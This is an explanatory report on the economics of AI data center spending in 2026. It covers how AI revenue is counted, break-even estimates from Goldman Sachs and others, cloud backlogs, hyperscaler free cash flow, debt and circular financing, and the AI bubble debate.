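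The three companies report revenue of $100, $60 and $40. That adds up to $200, although the law firm paid only $100, because the same money is counted again each time one company pays the next. If the cloud provider spends $25 on Nvidia chips, the total rises to $225. The cloud provider receives only 40 cents of each dollar the law firm spends, so an estimate of "AI revenue" depends heavily on whether it counts what users pay or what cloud providers receive.

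Figures for OpenAI's annualized revenue differ by $20 billion depending on how sales through partners are counted. News reports in September 2026 put it at $70 billion. Axios then reported, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026), that the $70 billion included those sales in full, as Anthropic's figures do.

Companies report some AI revenue under other categories. Meta earns its return on AI mainly by making advertisements more effective, according to the Chinese news report *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (Yicai, 2026), so the extra money shows up as advertising revenue.

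### A break-even example

PwC's figures for 2026 are $560 billion for equipment and $240 billion for buildings. If the equipment lasts five years, the buildings last twenty, and the owners want a 10% annual return, they need a fixed yearly amount, like a mortgage payment, that covers both the original cost and the return.

They also have to pay for electricity and staff. According to 张's *AI资本开支冲向1.7万亿美元，回报要达到什么水平才算合理？*, a Chinese summary of Goldman Sachs research, the bank assumes each gigawatt costs $42 billion to build and equip and $836 million a year to run. At those rates, $800 billion buys about 19 GW, which costs about $16 billion a year to run.

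| | Original cost | Yearly revenue to recover costs | Yearly revenue for a 10% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment, over 5 years | $560 billion | $112 billion | $148 billion |
| Buildings, over 20 years | $240 billion | $12 billion | $28 billion |
| Running costs | – | $16 billion | $16 billion |
| Total | $800 billion | $140 billion | $192 billion |

One year's spending therefore has to bring in about $192 billion a year for five years. After that, the owners have to replace the chips, although the buildings will last another fifteen years.

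The result is sensitive to how busy the computers are and how long the chips last. If a quarter of the computers stood idle, owners would have to charge a third more for the rest. Equipment that lasted only three years would raise the required revenue to about $269 billion.

Owners need additional revenue to cover each new year's purchases. If spending follows PwC's path to 2030, it will total about $4.7 trillion over five years, and owners would need roughly $1.1 trillion a year in revenue once everything was running. For comparison, Goldman Sachs puts world spending on software at about $1.5 trillion in 2026. Not all of the $1.1 trillion would have to come from AI, because PwC's total also covers ordinary computing.

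### Published estimates

Goldman Sachs has published several estimates of how much AI revenue is needed, and they appear to differ widely. In September 2026, a team led by its strategist Ryan Hammond estimated that the five hyperscalers need about $300 billion a year of AI revenue to break even. The team also wrote that users would have to spend about $1 trillion a year on AI applications for hyperscalers to earn strong returns and application companies to earn high margins. الاقتصادية published Bloomberg's story on the estimates in Arabic as *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026).

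| Estimate | What it measures | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hammond, break-even | AI revenue of five hyperscalers | about $300 billion |
| Hammond, strong returns | What users spend on AI applications | about $1 trillion |
| Sheridan, no return | Revenue from six companies' spending in 2026–27 | about $300 billion |
| Sheridan, 15% return | The same | about $470 billion |
| Snider, past returns maintained | Profit of the big technology companies | over $1 trillion |
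| Berezin | AI revenue if data center spending stays at its current level | up to $10 trillion |

The estimate by Eric Sheridan, who leads Goldman Sachs' internet and technology research, is the easiest to check. According to 赵, in *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？*, it covers the five hyperscalers plus SpaceX, which together spend $1.73 trillion in 2026 and 2027. The yearly revenue they need from 2028 through 2030 has three parts:

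- Depreciation comes to $276 billion, with computing equipment spread over five years and buildings over fifteen.
- Running about 41 GW of data centers costs $34 billion.
- A 15% return after tax requires $164 billion of profit before tax.

These add up to $474 billion. The first two parts come to $310 billion, which is why Sheridan's no-return estimate is so close to Hammond's break-even figure.

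Sheridan applies the 15% return to the companies' average yearly spending of $863 billion, half of the two-year total, so it is less demanding than it sounds. This is partly reasonable because the equipment will already have lost some of its value by 2028. But applying the 15% to the full $1.73 trillion would raise the required revenue to about $640 billion a year.

Hammond's $1 trillion is what users would spend, and only part of that would reach cloud providers. If the providers received 40%, as in the law firm example, they would get $400 billion. That is between Sheridan's two figures, so the two Goldman Sachs teams may not disagree much.

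Snider, another Goldman Sachs strategist, estimated the profit companies would need rather than the revenue. Fortune (2026) reported in January that big technology companies had been earning two or three times as much as they invested. To keep up those returns with average capex of $500 billion a year, they would need more than $1 trillion of annual profit, compared with the $450 billion that analysts expected for 2026. A company could fall well short of those returns and still make money on its data centers.

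Peter Berezin of BCA Research gives by far the highest figure, up to $10 trillion a year, or 9% of world output. Zhao doesn't explain how Berezin reached it. In the break-even example, owners who spent $800 billion every year would need to take in about $960 billion a year after five years and about $1.4 trillion after twenty. Users might have to pay two or three times as much, because other companies take a share first, but reaching $10 trillion would be hard without much higher spending or very high profit margins.

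An older rule of thumb fits the lower estimates. The investor David Cahn said that companies need revenue of about four times what they spend on Nvidia's data center products, according to Axios' *AI's problem* (2024). Judging by Lee and Greenbaum's figures, analysts expected Nvidia to sell about $370 billion in 2026, so the rule implies about $1.5 trillion in revenue, or $300 billion a year if the equipment earns it over five years.

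None of these estimates covers all the spending PwC expects by 2030. Sheridan's estimate excludes leases, joint ventures, and the $4.14 trillion that Goldman Sachs expects the six companies to spend from 2028 through 2030, which would require additional revenue.

### What AI earns now

AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud together took in about $110 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from roughly $71 billion a year earlier. Revenue rose 39% at AWS to $46 billion, 48% at Azure to $33 billion, and 103% at Google Cloud to $31 billion, according to Yicai.

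That increase is about $157 billion a year. Sheridan calculates that Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet need about $333 billion a year from their 2026–27 spending to earn the 15% return, and two more years of growth at this pace would add nearly that much. This comparison slightly favors the companies, because some of the new revenue comes from equipment they bought before 2026, and part of Google Cloud's growth comes from selling its TPU systems outright.

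Current operating margins also meet the roughly 35% that Sheridan's estimate requires, with AWS at 39% and Google Cloud at 36%. But a company starts depreciating a chip only when the chip goes into service, so much of what these companies bought in 2026 hasn't reduced their profits yet.

Order backlogs suggest that growth will continue. A backlog is the value of services that customers have agreed to buy but the company hasn't yet delivered. AWS, Azure and Google Cloud reported a combined backlog of $1.69 trillion in the second quarter, 152% more than a year earlier. Microsoft's commercial backlog was $677 billion at the end of September. The $1 trillion that Sheridan says the three companies need over 2028–30 is 59% of their combined backlog. The share is about 40% for Microsoft, 68% for Amazon and 78% for Alphabet.

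The backlog is a little less reassuring than those percentages make it seem. It includes some commitments unrelated to cloud computing, and the companies will deliver part of it before 2028 or with equipment they buy later. A large share comes from a few AI developers, which can pay only if investors keep funding them, as 赵 notes.

OpenAI, one of those developers, had annualized revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing." Two flat months don't disprove that, especially since annualized revenue is usually one month's sales multiplied by twelve.

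But OpenAI can't afford many months without revenue growth. In the third quarter it took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). That is a spending rate of about $84 billion a year. Even if costs stopped rising, revenue would have to grow by two-thirds from $50 billion to cover them. According to MacroMicro, the Wall Street Journal had earlier reported concern inside OpenAI that its computing commitments could become hard to fund if growth slowed.

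Anthropic may have grown faster. MacroMicro reports that by the middle of 2026 some projections put its revenue above $40 billion a year. That figure counts partner sales in full, so it isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's $50 billion. Hammond's team judged in September that AI revenue was still below the break-even level for hyperscalers but rising quickly.

The evidence from customers is weaker. Goldman Sachs found in June that 54% of companies had discussed AI and productivity on their latest earnings calls, but only 2% had quantified its effect on their earnings, according to 龙 in *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元*. Companies can benefit from AI without being able to measure the effect, and their growing cloud bills suggest that many think they do. But they are more likely to cut a cost they can't justify with numbers, and AI can cost more than planned, as it did at Uber, which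 used up its annual AI budget in one quarter.

Falling prices could hold revenue down even if use keeps growing. OpenAI and Anthropic were cutting prices in June to compete with each other. Goldman Sachs' *A generational infrastructure buildout might hinge on AI agents* estimates that 5 trillion chatbot queries a year would bring model developers only about $27 billion, or half a cent each. If the cost of computing fell a thousandfold over ten years, which Goldman Sachs considers conceivable, answering all those queries would cost well under $1 billion. Chatbots alone would then leave most of the new data centers idle. To fill them, people would have to use AI for work that needs much more computing, such as running agents.

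### How companies are paying for it

Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capital expenditure. For Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta combined, it was $62.4 billion in the year to September 2026, which is 70% less than the $209.1 billion of the year before, according to Fitzgerald. In the third quarter alone it was negative for every company except Microsoft:

| | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
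|---|---|
| Microsoft | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | –$2.1 billion |
| Alphabet | –$9.1 billion |
| Amazon | –$33.5 billion |
| Total | –$26.1 billion |

Alphabet's figure includes a $5.2 billion fine from the European Union, and the company had also bought parts for TPU systems it had not yet sold. Amazon's deficit is too large for one-off costs of that size to explain.

These companies' operations generated roughly $180 billion in cash during the quarter, an annual rate of $720 billion. If they spend $1 trillion in 2027, as Fitzgerald thinks likely, and that rate doesn't rise, they will be $280 billion short. If cash from operations grows by 25%, the gap shrinks to $100 billion. The credit rating agency S&P expects Oracle, SpaceX and these four to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, and thinks it may recover by 2029.

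The five hyperscalers are filling the gap by borrowing. They took on $121 billion of debt in the first ten and a half months of 2025, compared with an average of $28 billion a year over the previous five years (Fortune, 2025). In 2026 the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026).

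Borrowing $300 billion isn't alarming for companies this profitable. At 5% interest, it costs $15 billion a year, or about 3% of the $450 billion profit that analysts expected for 2026. Goldman Sachs estimated in June that hyperscalers could fund as much as $1.4 trillion of capex in 2027 from their own cash and by selling highly rated bonds. That is more than the $1.2 trillion Hammond's team expects them to spend.

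But the bond market also has limits, because many funds cap how much of any one company's debt they hold. A fund with a 3% cap has to stop buying Amazon bonds once they make up 3% of its holdings, however safe it thinks Amazon is. Goldman Sachs expects hyperscalers to reach such limits and turn more to private markets. Infrastructure funds had about $400 billion available to invest in September 2025, but they also buy roads, pipelines and power plants.

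Private credit (loans from investment funds rather than from banks or the public bond market) is likely to grow. Morgan Stanley estimated that the world would spend $2.9 trillion on data centers from 2025 through 2028, of which the largest cloud companies could pay $1.4 trillion from their own cash. It expected private credit to provide $800 billion of the rest and corporate bonds only $200 billion. These companies have already issued far more than $200 billion in bonds, which suggests that Morgan Stanley underestimated both total spending and investors' demand for the bonds.

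Smaller borrowers are less able to repay their loans if AI revenue falls short. Amazon can repay a loan with income from its other businesses, but a neocloud sells little except computing, so its lenders depend on its customers paying for that computing.

### Circular financing

Some of the money that seems to come from customers comes from suppliers. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer in exchange for shares. The developer uses the money to rent computing from a cloud company for $5 billion a year. To provide that computing, the cloud company borrows $10 billion to buy the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker has now sold $10 billion of chips, and the cloud company has a large new customer, before anyone outside these three companies has paid for AI.

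This can still turn out well. If users pay the developer $2 billion a year at first, it needs another $3 billion a year to cover the rent, so the chipmaker's $10 billion lasts a little over three years. If users are paying $5 billion a year by then, the developer can cover the rent itself and the chipmaker owns shares in a valuable company.

If users are still paying $2 billion, the developer stops paying rent, the cloud company can't repay its lenders, and the chipmaker loses its investment and some future sales. Because these losses would happen together, a lender that had spread its money across all three companies would be less diversified than it thought.

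Amazon and Alphabet own shares in Anthropic and sell it computing power, and Microsoft has the same relationship with OpenAI. Part of the $1.69 trillion backlog therefore comes from companies that the cloud providers helped fund. This makes the backlog weaker evidence of demand from users, although Anthropic and OpenAI both have tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue from customers.

The Bank of England warned in its late November 2026 Financial Stability Report that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque," which makes stress in one area more likely to spread to others. Investors can't easily judge that risk when separate companies hold some of the debt, as with Meta's Hyperion project.

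### The debate over an AI bubble

People who call AI a bubble may mean that share prices are too high or that companies are building too much, and the evidence for each is different. The Bank of England said that share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures, despite recent falls, and depended on AI delivering the profits investors expect. But in September the typical AI infrastructure company was trading at 22 times its expected profits, down from 32 in April, and hyperscalers' shares were at their cheapest in more than a decade by the same measure, according to الاقتصادية. Those valuations don't look much like a mania, unless the expected profits are too high.

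Investors have also become harder to please. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reported that Meta's shares fell in October after results that looked strong at first glance. A week later Alphabet lost almost 13%, or about $500 billion of market value, in its worst day ever, even though its cloud revenue had doubled. Chittum attributes part of the drop to Google Search growing 12% when analysts expected 15%, and to fears that AI is replacing it. Search pays for much of Alphabet's investment in AI, so losing it would reduce both Alphabet's revenue and its funding for AI.

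Whether companies are building too much is harder to judge, because a healthy business that grows quickly can spend more than it takes in for years. Suppose a company builds one data center in its first year, two in its second, four in its third and eight in its fourth. Each costs $100 million and earns $40 million a year for five years, starting the year after it is built, so each returns twice its cost. The company still spends $520 million more than it takes in during the fourth year. If each data center earned only $15 million a year, too little to recover its cost, the deficit would be $695 million. In both cases revenue would be growing quickly and free cash flow would be deeply negative.

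The difference between the two is how much each dollar of equipment earns. In *Beyond the Numbers* (2026), the investment firm LPL Financial similarly writes that the outcome depends less on whether there is demand for AI than on whether revenue can grow faster than the companies' assets. So far it is hard to tell whether it can. Combined cloud revenue at AWS, Azure and Google Cloud rose 56% in the year to the third quarter, while capex at the four largest spenders rose 84%. Revenue usually lags spending, because a data center earns nothing until it opens, but the gap can't stay this wide for long.

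Cloud executives say the returns are already good. Amazon told investors that its servers pay for themselves in about three years and last five or six, and SpaceX said it recovers its spending on AI computing in about one year, according to 张. Morgan Stanley assumes that rented GPUs earn about $22.9 billion a year per gigawatt, roughly twice the $11.6 billion needed for Sheridan's 15% return.

At October's rental price, a gigawatt of H100s would earn roughly $16 billion a year if customers rented all of them around the clock, or $12 billion if they rented three-quarters of them. The lower figure is just above Sheridan's threshold, even though the H100 is a four-year-old chip. Newer chips should earn more per gigawatt. But revenue would fall below the threshold if rents halved, which could easily happen once the chip shortage ends.

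The large cloud companies' spending currently looks more like early investment in a growing business than overbuilding, because they have customers waiting, good margins and manageable debt. The overbuilding argument is stronger for model developers and the companies that depend on them. If investors stopped funding OpenAI's losses, cloud providers would lose some of the orders that now justify their spending, and they would probably build less even though they could afford to continue.

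### Paying for data centers until 2050

The accounts are most useful for judging the next two or three years. They show that hyperscalers can probably finance their planned spending in 2027 and have orders to fill in 2028. Hammond's team expects growth in the five companies' capex to slow from about 100% in 2026 to 54% in 2027 and 12% in 2028, when capex would reach $1.4 trillion. Free cash flow should recover if revenue catches up during that slowdown. Otherwise, falling margins, write-downs and unpaid loans should appear in the accounts by the end of the decade.

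Current AI revenue and borrowing are weak evidence of whether the industry can pay for infrastructure through 2050. On a five-year cycle, owners will have replaced the chips they bought in 2026 four times by then, deciding each time whether another set was worth buying. Today's backlog doesn't cover any of those later purchases, and some of today's borrowers may no longer exist.

A rough estimate using the method of the break-even example is that PwC's path would require revenue of around $2.7 trillion a year in 2025 dollars to cover equipment bought from 2046 through 2050, the previous twenty years' buildings and the cost of running about 280 GW. That is about 1.2% of the world's output in 2050 if the world economy grows by 3% a year. An industry of that size is easy to imagine if AI does a good deal of the world's work, but 2026 balance sheets don't show whether it will.

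Borrowing should matter less in the long run, when PwC expects spending to grow by only about 2.5% a year. At that rate, a business whose revenue covered its depreciation could pay for about nine-tenths of its new equipment without borrowing. If revenue didn't cover depreciation, lenders could keep the business going for a while, but eventually its owners would stop replacing the chips.
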